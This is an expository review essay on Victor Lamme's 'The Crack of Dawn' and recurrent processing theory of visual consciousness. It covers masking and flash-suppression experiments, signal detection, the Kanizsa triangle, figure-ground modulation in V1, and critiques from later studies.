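# Victor Lamme's essay "The Crack of Dawn" on the boundary between unconscious and conscious vision

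## What the essay asks and the theory behind it

*The Crack of Dawn* is a 2015 essay on visual consciousness by Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam. Only part of the brain's visual processing comes with an experience of seeing. Lamme asks which visual functions and brain processes mark the change from unconscious processing to conscious vision. His answer is perceptual organization, meaning the grouping of image elements into objects and the separation of figure from background. He holds that the brain achieves this through signals that neurons send back and forth, not through signals that only travel forward.

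The essay appeared in Open MIND, an open-access collection edited by the philosophers Thomas Metzinger and Jennifer Windt. According to its *About this Collection*, it has 39 target papers, each with a commentary and a reply. Senior members of the MIND Group, a network of researchers that Metzinger founded in 2003, wrote the papers and replies. Junior members wrote the commentaries and served as anonymous reviewers. In her commentary on Lamme's essay, *Consciousness as Inference in Time*, the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni argued that his account needs more about prior knowledge and the flow of time. Lamme replied in *Predictive Coding Is Unconscious, so that Consciousness Happens Now*.

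### The camera that does not see

Lamme opens with a digital camera that can put a frame around a face, write the person's name underneath and wait to take the picture until everybody smiles. Connected to a computer, it can read handwriting, and surveillance cameras can outperform a human guard at picking out suspicious movements. Yet Lamme writes that the guard sees and the camera does not. He says he can vaguely understand how a brain recognizes a friend or guides a hand to a cup of coffee, but not why there is also an experience of seeing.

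The contrast identifies what Lamme wants to explain, but it doesn't prove anything by itself. He concedes in a note that he is assuming the camera is blind, since it might conceivably see but be unable to tell anyone. He thinks the evidence in the rest of the essay counts against this possibility.

Lamme's question is related to the "hard problem", David Chalmers's name for the question of why any physical process should come with experience. In its strict form, no account of a function or neural process could ever answer it. Lamme wants to tackle the hard problem, but only after finding the boundary between unconscious and conscious vision. He proposes to start with the functions closest to seeing, since some are plainly further from it than others. Explaining the reflex that pulls a hand out of a fire, for example, would do very little to explain consciousness. He hopes that once the boundary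 is found, the gap between neural processes and experience may disappear. He gives no argument for that hope, and the essay does not depend on it.

### Signals forward and signals back

Lamme already held recurrent processing theory when he wrote the essay. His earlier paper, *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), explains how it works. The theory is still one of the main contenders, and Mudrik and colleagues (2025) list it with three rivals whose proponents debated one another at a consciousness conference in 2022.

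When an image falls on the retina, signals pass to the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive them, and then to successively higher visual areas. Each level needs only about 10 milliseconds. This first pass, called the feedforward sweep, runs through the visual areas in about 100 milliseconds or less. About 100 to 150 milliseconds after the image arrives, the signals have spread through the whole brain, including the areas that prepare movements. The neurons respond selectively from their first impulses, some to motion or colour and others to faces. According to Lamme, none of this produces an experience, however far forward the signals get.

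Lamme's theory holds that experience needs recurrent processing, in which higher areas send signals back to lower ones through feedback connections and neurons within an area exchange signals through horizontal connections. Part of the evidence comes from transcranial magnetic stimulation, which briefly disrupts a patch of cortex with a magnetic pulse over the scalp. A pulse over V1 and its neighbours disrupts awareness of a stimulus when it comes about 100 milliseconds after the stimulus, long after the first signals have moved on to other areas. A pulse over higher areas has to come earlier to have this effect. If V1 only relayed signals to higher areas, the pulse over V1 should have to come first, so Lamme infers that the late pulse disrupts awareness by cutting off feedback to V1.

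That makes a decent case that recurrent processing is necessary for seeing. Whether it is enough is a much harder question, which depends on a distinction introduced by the philosopher Ned Block. Phenomenal consciousness is having an experience, and access consciousness is having its content available for report, memory and reasoning. The two normally occur together, as when a person sees a red cup and can say so and reach for it. The dispute is over whether phenomenal consciousness can occur without access consciousness.

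In an experiment that Lamme described in 2006, subjects watched a stream of black and white letters and reported the white vowels, while square figures made of texture occasionally appeared around the letters. Afterwards half the subjects said they had seen no squares, a case of inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something unexpected while attending to something else. Recordings of these subjects' brain activity nevertheless showed recurrent interactions between visual areas in response to the squares. Their reports can't settle whether they had no experience of the squares or had one and lost it before anybody asked.

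Lamme favours the second account. His 2006 paper distinguished the feedforward sweep, recurrent processing among visual areas, and recurrent processing that extends to the frontal and parietal cortex. By 2010 he had turned these three types of processing into four stages.

| Stage | Where the signals go | Experience, according to Lamme |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Superficial feedforward | Forward, through early visual areas only | None |
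| 2. Deep feedforward | Forward, as far as frontal and motor areas | None |
| 3. Superficial recurrent | Back and forth among visual areas | Begins here, without access |
| 4. Widespread recurrent | Back and forth among visual, frontal and parietal areas | Present, with access |

Stage 3 is where he parts company with global workspace theory, whose supporters hold that a content becomes conscious when a network including frontal and parietal areas makes it available to the rest of the brain. For them experience starts at Stage 4. (In *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (2020) Lamme again has four stages, but sorts them by how visible and how well attended the stimulus is.)

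### Why the dolphin is not a fish

Arguing over the squares directly had produced a stalemate, and the essay's method is a way around it. Suppose somebody doubts whether a dolphin is a fish or a mammal. Studying the dolphin alone will not help much. Zoologists do better to start with animals that nobody disputes, such as sole, tuna and piranha on one side and dogs, cows and monkeys on the other, and ask what separates them. The key differences are in how they breathe and reproduce. These features also explain others, such as why mammals could spread over the land. By these criteria the dolphin is a mammal. Its swimming and its life in groups are irrelevant, and there is no need for an intermediate category such as "fishy mammal".

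In 2006, Lamme used the example of the dolphin to argue that science sometimes overrules appearances. In 2015, he used it to explain a procedure in which he would compare undisputed seeing with undisputed absence of seeing, find the defining features, and only then return to the disputed cases.

An undisputed case of conscious experience is easy to find. An awake person who says she sees a face, names its owner and describes the colour of the eyes and hair is having a conscious experience, unless one denies that anyone ever has one.

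The "fish" are harder. Dreamless sleep and anaesthesia qualify, though it is awkward to show pictures to someone in either state, and brain signals are then the only measure of what still gets through. Among awake people Lamme picks blindsight, in which patients with damage to V1 report seeing nothing in part of the visual field and can still guess well above chance whether something there is, say, moving up or down. He adds techniques that make a stimulus invisible to healthy subjects:

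- In masking, the experimenter shows a target very briefly and another stimulus immediately after it.
- In dichoptic masking, the two eyes receive versions of the target in opposite colours, which cancel out when the brain fuses them.
- In continuous flash suppression, one eye receives the target and the other a rapid stream of brightly coloured patches. The target disappears, although it may break through after a while.

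Lamme leaves out several conditions that other researchers treat as standard examples of unconscious vision, because a failure of language, attention or memory could have kept the person from reporting a sensation they had. A split-brain patient, whose cerebral hemispheres no longer communicate, will deny having seen an object on her left and then draw it with her left hand. Her right hemisphere processed the object but cannot talk, so she may have experienced the object without being able to say so. Patients with neglect, usually after damage to the parietal cortex, fail to attend to one side of space. Inattentional blindness may also be a failure of attention, or one of memory.

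Lamme argues that masking leaves no such loophole. The subject attends fully to the right spot, ready to press a button as soon as the target appears, and still performs at chance. He sees "no conceivable reason" why she would fail to report a percept if she had one.

"At chance" has to mean something strict here, because people differ in how readily they say "seen". Lamme therefore asks for signal detection theory, a statistical method that separates what observers can tell apart from their willingness to say yes. It uses the hit rate H, the share of trials with a target on which the subject says "seen", and the false-alarm rate F, the share of trials without a target on which she says the same. Sensitivity is

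d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Take a shy observer who says "seen" on 16% of target trials and 2% of empty ones, and a bolder observer with 50% and 14%. The shy one looks nearly blind to the target, but d′ is about 1.1 for both of them. True invisibility means d′ = 0, with "seen" just as frequent when nothing was there.

This rules out the common shortcut of using a mask that works only some of the time and analysing the trials on which subjects said "not seen". A cautious subject may well say "not seen" on some trials when she had a faint sensation. Caution can also lead a subject to report nothing even though recurrent processing occurred. In a monkey experiment that Lamme cited in 2006, the experimenters raised the number of trials without a figure, which made the animal more reluctant to report one. Recurrent signals in V1 then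 appeared even on trials when it reported no figure.

Two items on Lamme's list look doubtful by this standard. Researchers who use continuous flash suppression often measure how long a stimulus takes to break through. Lamme admits that this measure is open to response bias and that stricter studies are scarce, but he still cites several breakthrough results. Blindsight raises a similar worry, because patients who guess well but say "I see nothing" might just be reporting very cautiously. Lamme argued in 2006 that these patients cannot tell presence from absence, that the unseen stimuli never prompt them to act spontaneously, and that nothing restores normal vision in the damaged field. This is a reasonable answer, but it leaves blindsight open to dispute.

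### Does the choice of cases decide the result?

A more basic objection applies even if every item on the list is secure. Phillips (2018), in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, points out that researchers use report and deliberate action to pick their clear cases, and that these are equally signs of access. The clear cases of consciousness therefore also involve access, and the clear cases of its absence involve neither. Comparing the two groups can show which features accompany consciousness and access together, but not which of the two a given feature belongs to.

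The dolphin example has the same problem. Sole, tuna and piranha live in water, while dogs, cows and monkeys live on land. For these six animals, living in water separates fish from mammals as well as gills do, and by that criterion the dolphin is a fish. Zoologists can dismiss swimming as a criterion because breathing and reproduction explain so much else about the animals, including where they can live. Lamme needs a similar argument to dismiss report as a criterion for consciousness, and the starting cases cannot provide one.

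Lamme had offered two arguments for recurrence in 2006. The first is that masked stimuli briefly activate even frontal neurons, so frontal activity alone cannot be what makes a state conscious, and recurrence looks like the better candidate. But a workspace theorist can agree that a brief feedforward signal in the frontal cortex is not enough. Masking does not test the open question of whether recurrent processing confined to the visual areas is enough. Lamme's other argument is that recurrent processing makes connected neurons active at the same time, which is required for lasting changes in their connections and so for learning. He says it is hard to see why it should matter whether those neurons are in the back or the front of the head. This is the right kind of argument, since it would explain something further about conscious states, but it persuades only someone who already thinks that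 learning is close to what consciousness is.

In Lamme's defence, I think the list is mostly not rigged in favour of a theory on which report is inessential to consciousness, because workspace theorists also count the reported face as conscious and the fully masked target as unconscious.

By leaving neglect and inattentional blindness off the list, Lamme suspends judgement on whether they are conscious. This is fair, because classifying inattentional blindness either way would have ruled out one of the candidates for the mark of seeing. If he had put it among the "fish" (the unconscious cases), recurrent processing in visual areas would have appeared in both groups and could not have been that mark. Putting it among the "mammals" (the conscious cases) would have ruled out the frontal and parietal network instead.

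His reason for suspending it is less neutral. Saying that attention or memory stands between a sensation and its report assumes that the sensation is complete before either acts on it. Someone who thinks access makes a state conscious will reject that assumption and see neglect as a good example of missing consciousness. Even for masking, the argument has a small gap, because the mask might erase a very brief experience before the subject can judge that she had one, even if her finger is already on the button. This makes little practical difference, since both camps already count masked targets as unseen.

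Tim Bayne and Nicholas Shea propose a method similar to the dolphin method that might supply the missing argument. In *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds* they compare consciousness to hepatitis, which doctors once diagnosed from jaundice, fever and the patient's history. Investigators studied which signs clustered together, looked for the causes, and found several viruses. Tests for the viruses can now correct a diagnosis based on symptoms. If the signs of consciousness cluster in the same way, finding the cause could one day let researchers identify conscious experience even when a person doesn't report it. Phillips doubts that this gets around the puzzle, and nobody has yet found such a cause.

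Much of the essay does not depend on whether report is essential to seeing. Experiments on the agreed cases can show which visual functions survive anaesthesia or an effective mask and which fail. But the question matters when Lamme applies the results to people who were attending to something else and say they saw nothing.

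## Visual functions that work without conscious seeing

Lamme first considers categorization, in which the visual system signals that a stimulus has some feature or belongs to some class, such as "vertical" or "face". He concludes that it needs no consciousness, although it looks like a good candidate for the mark of seeing, since recognizing a face seems to be largely a matter of telling it apart from teapots and houses. He finds the evidence mixed for interference, in which one part of an image changes the apparent brightness or colour of another. He considers it unclear whether consciousness is needed for inference, in which the visual system adds something that the image does not strictly contain. Later experiments have changed what the evidence supports, mostly for inference and for the more ambitious claims about categorization.

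### Sorting edges, digits and faces

A visual neuron that responds selectively, for example to a tilted edge or a face, is already categorizing. Lamme reports that most such neurons are as selective in an anaesthetized animal as in an awake one. Some neurons in V1 even respond to stripes too closely spaced, or flicker too fast, for anyone to perceive.

Other experiments suggest that people also categorize unseen stimuli by meaning. In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked people whether a number was larger or smaller than 5. *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing* describes how they first flashed another number, the prime, between strings of random letters that made it invisible. People answered faster when the prime and the visible number were on the same side of 5. According to *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers*,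 this happened whether the numbers appeared as digits or as words, so similar shapes cannot explain it. Dehaene's group thinks that people prepare a series of mental steps for the visible number and unknowingly apply them to the prime as well. *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes* notes that many laboratories have found the effect.

It is less certain what the effect proves. Researchers usually check that people cannot identify the prime when asked directly, show that it still changes their reaction times, and conclude that the brain has processed it unconsciously. In *Number processing outside awareness?*, Zerweck, Kao and colleagues (2021) argue that this reasoning produces spurious results because it doesn't involve comparing how sensitive the two tests are.

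Suppose the prime shifts reaction times by 10 milliseconds, and a person's reaction times have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. The shift is easy to detect over several thousand trials, but anyone using a single reaction time to judge which kind of prime came first would be right only about 52% of the time. A person who identifies the prime on 52 out of 100 trials appears to be guessing. The reaction-time and identification tests could therefore reflect the same small amount of information about the prime, and the results wouldn't show that unconscious processing had got any further than awareness.

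Lamme also cites evidence from brain imaging, which does not depend on reaction times. Konstantinos Moutoussis and Semir Zeki (2002) used dichoptic masking to hide pictures of faces and houses. The pictures still activated the brain regions that specialize in each category, including the fusiform face area.

The result can be different with continuous flash suppression. *Size Aftereffects Are Eliminated When Adaptor Stimuli Are Prevented from Reaching Awareness* cites an experiment in which suppressed faces no longer activated the fusiform face area but did activate the amygdala. Persuh (2018), in *The Fata Morgana of Unconscious Perception*, describes a comparison by Fogelson and colleagues, who hid the same pictures of faces and tools in two ways. Under flash suppression, only the occipital cortex at the back of the brain carried information about the category. When the experimenters alternated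 opposite colours so fast that they blended, temporal and frontal regions carried it too.

This does not refute Lamme, because categorization can happen without seeing if it survives even one method that truly abolishes seeing. The other methods may stop the signal earlier. But the different results do mean that "invisible" covers several different brain states. Lamme is also cautious about how detailed unconscious categorization gets. In one masking study, hidden faces primed recognition of the same person only if the person was famous, so the brain may have registered something like fame rather than identity.

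### What a face neuron leaves out

If a neuron can signal "face" without an experience of a face, seeing must involve more than that signal. Lamme explains the difference with an example from Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist who links consciousness to the integration of information. A photodiode, which is a light sensor, can tell a white screen from a black one. If the two are equally likely, its signal carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information. A person who sees the black screen also distinguishes it from a red screen, a black table, a dog, a sound and every other experience she might have had. Picking out one of a million equally likely possibilities takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits.

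A face neuron resembles the photodiode. It distinguishes faces from everything else and responds to them in much the same way whatever their colour, size or expression. By contrast, the person in Lamme's example sees the brown face of a sad-looking friend called Peter.

Comparing one neuron with a whole person is a little unfair, since a large population of neurons could together signal the colour, the expression and the identity. A camera with millions of pixels also carries plenty of information. Tononi argues that each pixel works independently, so the sensor could be cut into millions of tiny cameras without losing anything, whereas conscious sensations are integrated. Lamme therefore looks next at functions in which neurons influence one another.

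### Brightness and colour

A grey disk looks brighter on a dark background than on a light one. Harris, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2011), in *Contextual Illusions Reveal the Limit of Unconscious Visual Processing*, tested whether people have to see the background to experience this illusion. They showed one eye two identical grey disks on a background that shaded from black to white. They showed the other eye flashing patterns that hid the background, a technique called continuous flash suppression, with two holes that kept the disks visible. The ten participants picked the disk on the dark side as brighter on 74% of trials. When the disks really differed in brightness, they were right on 91% of trials. When asked which side of the hidden background was darker, they were right on 51%, no better than guessing.

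The illusion weakened when the experimenters enlarged the disks but not the holes, which put the disks' edges further behind the mask. This suggests a simple mechanism at the edges. Recordings from anaesthetized animals also point to an early, unconscious process, since neurons in cat V1 already track perceived brightness. The analysis has the weakness Lamme warned about, because Harris and colleagues kept only the 85% of trials on which people called the background invisible. The chance score on the background largely answers that concern. But in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, Lamme says that such effects had not passed the strictest test of invisibility.

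The colour we see depends on more than wavelength. A banana reflects different wavelengths at dawn and at sunset but looks yellow both times, because the visual system discounts the lighting. This is called colour constancy. In experiments published in 2004 and 2007, Bruno Breitmeyer and colleagues separated wavelength from perceived colour by using pale blue, green and white disks as primes for a later colour judgement. The white disk looked more like the blue one, but the light it gave off was closer to that of the green one. It worked like a green prime when a mask hid it and like a blue prime when people could see it.

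Unconscious processing apparently depended on wavelength and conscious processing on colour. A mask also cuts processing short, so the brain may not have had time to work out the colour. This explanation would pose little problem for Lamme, who ties consciousness to slower, recurrent processing.

The evidence from patients is less clear. People with blindsight lack colour constancy in the blind part of their visual field, but other long-range colour interactions remain there. Some forms of constancy also begin in the retina. Lamme concludes that brightness illusions depend on largely unconscious mechanisms, whereas the step from wavelength to colour more likely accompanies the step to conscious vision. He leaves the question open until researchers agree on how the brain computes colour.

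### The Kanizsa triangle

Nearly all the evidence on inference comes from one figure, the Kanizsa triangle. Three black disks, each missing a wedge like a Pac-Man, face one another. People see a white triangle lying on top of three whole disks, with edges where the paper is blank and a surface slightly brighter than its surroundings. The visual system arrives at this interpretation because it requires no coincidence. A triangle would cover parts of the disks from many viewpoints, while three separate Pac-Men would have to line up exactly by chance.

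Harris and colleagues also tested this illusion. They masked the Pac-Men with flashing patterns, but not the area where the triangle's sides would appear. Seven people judged whether the triangle pointed left or right. They were correct on 97% of trials without the mask and 51% with it, so the illusion seemed to depend on awareness of the Pac-Men.

Wang, Weng and He (2012), in *Perceptual Grouping without Awareness*, came to a different conclusion by timing how long a suppressed figure took to break through. Pac-Men arranged to form an illusory triangle appeared after about 1.9 seconds, and the same Pac-Men turned at random appeared after 2.4. In another group, the triangle took 2.4 seconds and Pac-Men that all faced outwards took 3.0. Because people might respond faster to a triangle once it is visible, Wang and colleagues also showed the figures to both eyes, fading in slowly over moving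 noise. The triangle was then faster by only 77 and 175 milliseconds. They think breakthrough time may be a more sensitive measure than asking people to judge an illusory shape, but concede that it is not direct evidence of illusory contours.

The third result comes from Anthony Marcel (1998), who showed two blindsight patients two Pac-Men where they could see them and one in the blind field. The patients detected completed triangles about 80% of the time, though they were at chance on the shape of the Pac-Man in the blind field. One described the triangle as brighter and "on top of something". But two of the three Pac-Men were in plain view, and the patient evidently saw the triangle. Unseen input therefore contributed to a conscious inference, which is a weaker finding than an inference made entirely outside awareness.

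Because these results conflicted, Lamme called the relation between inference and consciousness unclear. Evidence since then has mostly gone against the idea that the triangle is inferred unconsciously.

In *No evidence for surface organization in Kanizsa configurations during continuous flash suppression* (2015), Moors, Wagemans and colleagues repeated Wang's experiment and again found that the triangle-type arrangement broke through suppression faster. They then added crosses, whose edges line up without producing an illusory surface, and curved Pac-Men, which produce a surface without aligned edges. In their first experiment, all three figures broke through faster in the standard arrangement than with their parts rotated. In the second, the advantage was clear for the ordinary Pac-Men and the crosses but doubtful for the curved ones, so an illusory surface could not be the cause. Moors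 and colleagues suspect that the standard arrangements contained more horizontal and vertical edges, to which vision is especially sensitive. This can't fully explain Wang's result, though, because turning a Pac-Man by 180 degrees doesn't change the orientation of its edges.

Flash suppression might also have disrupted the illusion for a reason unrelated to awareness, since neurons that combine signals from both eyes help to produce it. Banica and Schwarzkopf (2016), in *Induction of Kanizsa Contours Requires Awareness of the Inducing Context*, therefore showed both eyes the same images. When brief masks covered the Pac-Men, 17 people judged the direction of a faint real triangle correctly on 71% of trials and that of the illusory one on 51%. In another experiment, five trained observers placed a small dot relative to an illusory edge. They were much more precise when the illusion was visible,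 but this benefit vanished when rapid flicker hid the Pac-Men for half a second. The samples were small and the statistical support for "no effect" was weak, but the results from both methods were consistent with those of Harris and colleagues.

Some findings conflict with this. Kimchi, Devyatko and Sabary (2018) cite two masking experiments in which hidden Kanizsa figures influenced a later judgement of shape. Nikiforova, Cowell and Huber (2023), in *Gestalt formation promotes awareness of suppressed visual stimuli during binocular rivalry*, again found that aligned Pac-Men broke through faster, this time with closely matched edges. Participants stopped each trial as soon as anything appeared and reported which Pac-Men they had seen. They tended to see aligned ones together.

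Nikiforova and colleagues suggest that flash suppression makes perception very slow, and that a figure breaks through when the brain manages to form a meaningful whole. They do not conclude that people had unconsciously perceived the illusory shape. Similarly, someone who stares at a very faint photograph and finally makes out a frightened face has not been unconsciously perceiving the fear all along. On this account, breakthrough times measure how quickly conscious perception arises, so a shorter time is not evidence of unconscious inference.

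### If unconscious vision does less

This criticism applies to much more than the triangle. Gayet, Van der Stigchel and Paffen (2014), in *Breaking continuous flash suppression*, describe how the breakthrough method revived claims of high-level unconscious processing, which researchers had traditionally thought such suppression would prevent. Lamme relies on several of these claims. He cites an experiment by Mudrik and colleagues (2011) in which scenes with an object out of place, such as a cook taking a chessboard out of the oven, broke through suppression sooner than ordinary scenes. The brain seemed to have registered the mismatch before the person saw the scene.

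Studies using flash suppression have claimed that people unconsciously analyse natural scenes, faces, language and arithmetic, but Banica and Schwarzkopf report that several such claims had failed to replicate. Heyman and Moors (2014), in *Frequent Words Do Not Break Continuous Flash Suppression Differently from Infrequent*, found that real words broke through suppression no faster than invented ones, using a set-up sensitive enough to reproduce the known difference between upright and inverted faces. However, Koivisto and Grassini (2018), in *Unconscious response priming during continuous flash suppression*, found that hidden arrows affected responses even on trials where people reported no awareness and could only guess the direction. This is evidence that people process shape unconsciously, but it is little evidence about whether they process meaning that way.

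Lamme's basic claim about categorization still holds. Feature tuning under anaesthesia does not depend on anyone's report or reaction time, and Moutoussis and Zeki's experiment did not require the hidden faces to become visible. Persuh argues that such effects should not be called "unconscious perception", since nobody has been shown to clap in response to a masked word "CLAP". Lamme can accept this because his claim requires only that the processing occur without an experience.

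His conclusion that a function's complexity has nothing to do with whether it needs consciousness is more vulnerable. It rests on a surprising contrast between the brain's ability to judge the size of an unseen number and its inability to group a few unseen line segments into a square. If reading numbers and making sense of scenes also turned out to require consciousness, a simpler explanation would be that only easy functions run unconsciously. Grouping would still belong with conscious vision, but it would no longer stand out as the boundary between unconscious and conscious vision.

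Negative results need the same care as positive ones. Nikiforova and colleagues cite evidence that flash suppression acts like a reduction in contrast and weakens activity even in V1. A function may therefore fail under suppression because too little of the signal gets through, rather than because it needs consciousness.

Lamme classes the Kanizsa triangle as inference, but seeing it also takes perceptual organization, because the brain has to group the Pac-Men and place a figure in front of a background. Wang and colleagues presented their result as perceptual grouping without awareness, which would have been a counterexample to the essay's main answer had it held up. The later failures to find an unconscious triangle support that answer, and in a 2020 paper Lamme listed the illusion among the functions that depend strongly on consciously seeing the stimulus. In the same paper he still allowed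 that inference may sometimes run to completion in people who report seeing nothing, so he had not settled which side of the boundary inference belongs on.

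## Grouping and figure-ground segregation as the mark of conscious seeing

Lamme's firmest claim is that perceptual organization fails when conscious seeing fails, even though neurons still register the individual elements. The claim covers only some kinds of grouping, which he identifies using a distinction from the neuroscientist Pieter Roelfsema.

A base grouping is a combination of features built into the tuning of single neurons. A neuron in V1 may respond best to an edge with a particular tilt, direction of motion and depth, and it responds only within its receptive field, a small part of the visual field. Neurons can get such tuning by combining signals from earlier cells. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, for instance, proposed that a V1 neuron detects a tilted edge because its input comes from retinal cells lying in a row. Base groupings survive anaesthesia and masking, so Lamme classes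 them as unconscious.

In incremental grouping, no single neuron is tuned to the combination, so many neurons have to influence one another over time before any of them can signal it. Lamme ties this kind of grouping to consciousness.

### The textured square

Lamme's main example is a square made of short line segments that all tilt one way, on a background of segments that tilt the other way. The square and background are equally bright and differ only in the tilt of their segments, but people still see a square lying on top of a background.

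The square is about 4 degrees of visual angle wide, and a V1 receptive field covers about 1 degree. A neuron whose receptive field lies well inside the square therefore gets the same input as it would from a background of line segments with the same tilt. In 1995, Lamme published recordings from awake monkeys in which V1 neurons responded identically to the square and the background for about 100 milliseconds, then more strongly to the square. This difference is called figure-ground modulation. Because the input inside the receptive field was the same in both cases, the neurons must have received information about the rest of the image.

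The neurons might merely have been responding to a nearby edge. Zipser and colleagues (1996) tested this by using depth to make the same patch of texture look like either a square floating in front of its surroundings or background seen through a frame. The neurons responded more strongly only when the patch looked like a figure.

### When the square goes unseen

The modulation disappears under anaesthesia, while the same neurons remain selective for orientation and motion. Some effects of a neuron's surroundings survive, but Lamme says these are mostly short-range, reaching barely beyond the receptive field. *Dependence of contextual modulation in macaque V1 on interlaminar signal flow* cites many experiments that found such effects in anaesthetized animals, so the mere influence of context cannot be the mark of seeing.

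The choice of drug may matter too. *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches* describes weak figure-ground signals in V4, a higher visual area, in monkeys that remained conscious on the painkiller fentanyl. The earlier V1 experiment used isoflurane, which causes unconsciousness and affects feedback and feedforward signals differently in the auditory cortex of rodents. If isoflurane weakens feedback directly, it would remove the modulation whether or not consciousness depends on it.

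Masking avoids this problem because the animal stays awake. In a 2002 experiment by Lamme, Zipser and Henk Spekreijse, a textured square appeared to the left or right of a monkey's fixation point, and the monkey had to move its eyes to the square. A mask of randomly placed squares followed. When the mask came within 50 milliseconds of the square's appearance, the monkeys chose the correct side no more often than chance. V1 showed no figure-ground modulation at these delays, although its neurons still responded vigorously and selectively to orientation. As the delay increased further, the monkeys' accuracy rose quickly and the modulation returned.

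This is good evidence because performance at chance meets Lamme's strict standard of invisibility. But a mask that arrives so early can interrupt any process that takes longer than 50 milliseconds. The experiment therefore shows that figure-ground modulation and seeing disappear together, but it does not establish that the modulation is the slow process that seeing depends on.

The monkeys' mistakes allow detected and missed figures to be compared without changing the image. Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme (2001), in *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex*, found that the V1 response after 100 milliseconds was selectively weaker when monkeys failed to detect a figure. As the essay describes the experiment, monkeys had to look towards a textured figure, or keep their gaze still on the 20% of trials without one. They kept still on about 8% of trials with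 a figure, as if to signal that nothing was there, and the modulation was absent on those trials.

A 1995 study by Moore and colleagues gives a reason to take keeping still as a sign of not seeing. They used a similar task with monkeys that had lost V1 on one side of the brain. When the monkeys had to choose a location, they responded to stimuli in the blind half of the visual field as well. When they could also indicate that nothing was there, they responded only to stimuli in the intact half. This pattern resembles blindsight in people.

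A monkey might also keep still because its attention has lapsed, and Lamme excludes lapses of attention from his clear cases of unconscious vision. In later recordings, V1 was slightly less active and less synchronized just before a missed figure, which would fit a lapse. Lamme could answer that figure-ground signals survive inattention in other experiments, so a lapse alone should not eliminate them.

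Lamme's interpretation of the misses is also somewhat circular. When extra blank trials made monkeys more cautious and modulation appeared without a report, he counted the figures as seen. He may be right, but because he uses modulation to decide which missed figures were unseen, the misses are not independent evidence that modulation goes with seeing. The masking experiment does not have this weakness.

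Lamme also describes a human experiment by Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues (2012). They drew faces with line segments and showed each eye a version with the segments oriented differently. Depending on the orientations chosen, the face either stayed visible or disappeared because the two images cancelled out when the brain fused them. The fusiform face area distinguished faces from other stimuli equally well whether or not the face was visible. A classifier trained on brain responses to visible faces could also recognize the responses to invisible ones.

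Unlike invisible faces, visible faces produced strong interactions between the face area and earlier visual areas, more synchronized brain activity and figure-ground modulation. The study is one of Lamme's best pieces of evidence because it uses closely matched images to separate categorization from integration. However, it measures interaction by how activity in two regions varies together, which can't show by itself that the face area was sending signals back.

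The result also raises a difficulty for Lamme. Only texture distinguished the face from its background, so the visual system must have partly separated them before the face area could respond, apparently without awareness. To keep his claim, Lamme needs to distinguish finding a figure's boundaries from representing its whole surface as a figure, and his account of the circuit gives him a way to do this.

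### How the figure fills in

In an intact monkey, the extra activity in V1 appears first at the square's boundary and then spreads across its interior. Lamme and colleagues removed a belt of cortex surrounding V1 and V2, the next visual area, including all or parts of V4 and of MT, an area specialized for motion. The stronger response at the boundary remained, but the filling-in of the surface disappeared. (The essay's text credits this experiment to "Lamme et al. 1998b", which in its reference list is the anaesthesia paper. The caption correctly gives 1998a, a review of feedforward, horizontal and feedback processing.)

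A computer model that Roelfsema and colleagues published in 2002 explains the two steps:

1. Neurons tuned to the same orientation inhibit one another through horizontal connections. Near the boundary, fewer of a neuron's neighbours are responding to the same orientation, so it gets less inhibition and responds more strongly.
2. Higher areas, whose neurons have larger receptive fields, send excitatory feedback to the V1 neurons responding to the square. This raises activity across its whole surface.

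Lamme suggests that figure-ground modulation comes so late because it needs both horizontal and feedback connections. Feedback fibres carry signals at about 3.5 metres per second, as fast as feedforward fibres, but horizontal fibres are about ten times slower. Horizontal connections also help explain the Gestalt laws, the rules by which people group image elements. They are strongest between neurons that are close together, prefer similar orientations or have receptive fields along the same line. These patterns correspond to grouping by proximity, similarity and good continuation.

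Other interventions gave mixed results. Inactivating V2 had no effect on short- and medium-range contextual effects in V1. Cooling MT changed figure-ground signals in V1, but it affected the early part of the response, and the figures differed from their backgrounds mainly in contrast. Lamme concludes that some contextual effects depend on feedback and others do not.

A lesion is permanent, so it cannot show when the missing signals matter. In 2021 Kirchberger and colleagues used optogenetics, which lets researchers switch off chosen neurons with light, to silence V1 in mice during the later part of its response. They found that the mice needed this activity to separate figure from ground. Silencing higher visual areas reduced the modulation in V1. The team also found that figures activated one class of inhibitory neurons in V1 and suppressed another, which released V1's excitatory neurons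 from inhibition.

This is much stronger evidence that recurrence produces figure-ground segregation than Lamme had in 2015, because the experimenters interfered with the late activity directly. We learn less about consciousness from it, because the experiment doesn't show whether a mouse that can no longer find the figure has lost an experience as well as a visual ability.

### Seeing without recurrence, and recurrence without seeing

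*Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010), a commentary on Lamme's earlier work, challenges the theory on both counts. It argues that people may consciously perceive the gist of a scene through feedforward processing alone. It also cites recordings in which objects produced recurrent processing in the visual cortex even though observers could not see them.

The argument from gist is weaker than it looks. Lamme agrees that the feedforward sweep can categorize a scene, but he denies that this is enough for an experience, and recurrent processing has normally started by the time anybody reports the gist. A decisive experiment would have to block recurrence and leave the experience intact. In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), which includes statements by leading theorists, Lamme accepts that this result would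 be a big challenge to his theory and suggests looking for it by blocking feedback with drugs or optogenetics.

A face on a blank background is a more awkward case. Lamme concedes in a note that the brain must separate this face from its background too, and that this kind of segregation "clearly does not depend on consciousness". His claim is therefore about harder cases, such as textured figures. Seijdel, Loke and colleagues (2021) support this distinction between easy and hard cases in *On the Necessity of Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition*. They showed 60 people objects on increasingly complex backgrounds and found that recurrent processing was critical for recognition when the scene had to be segmented, while feedforward activity might be enough for an isolated object.

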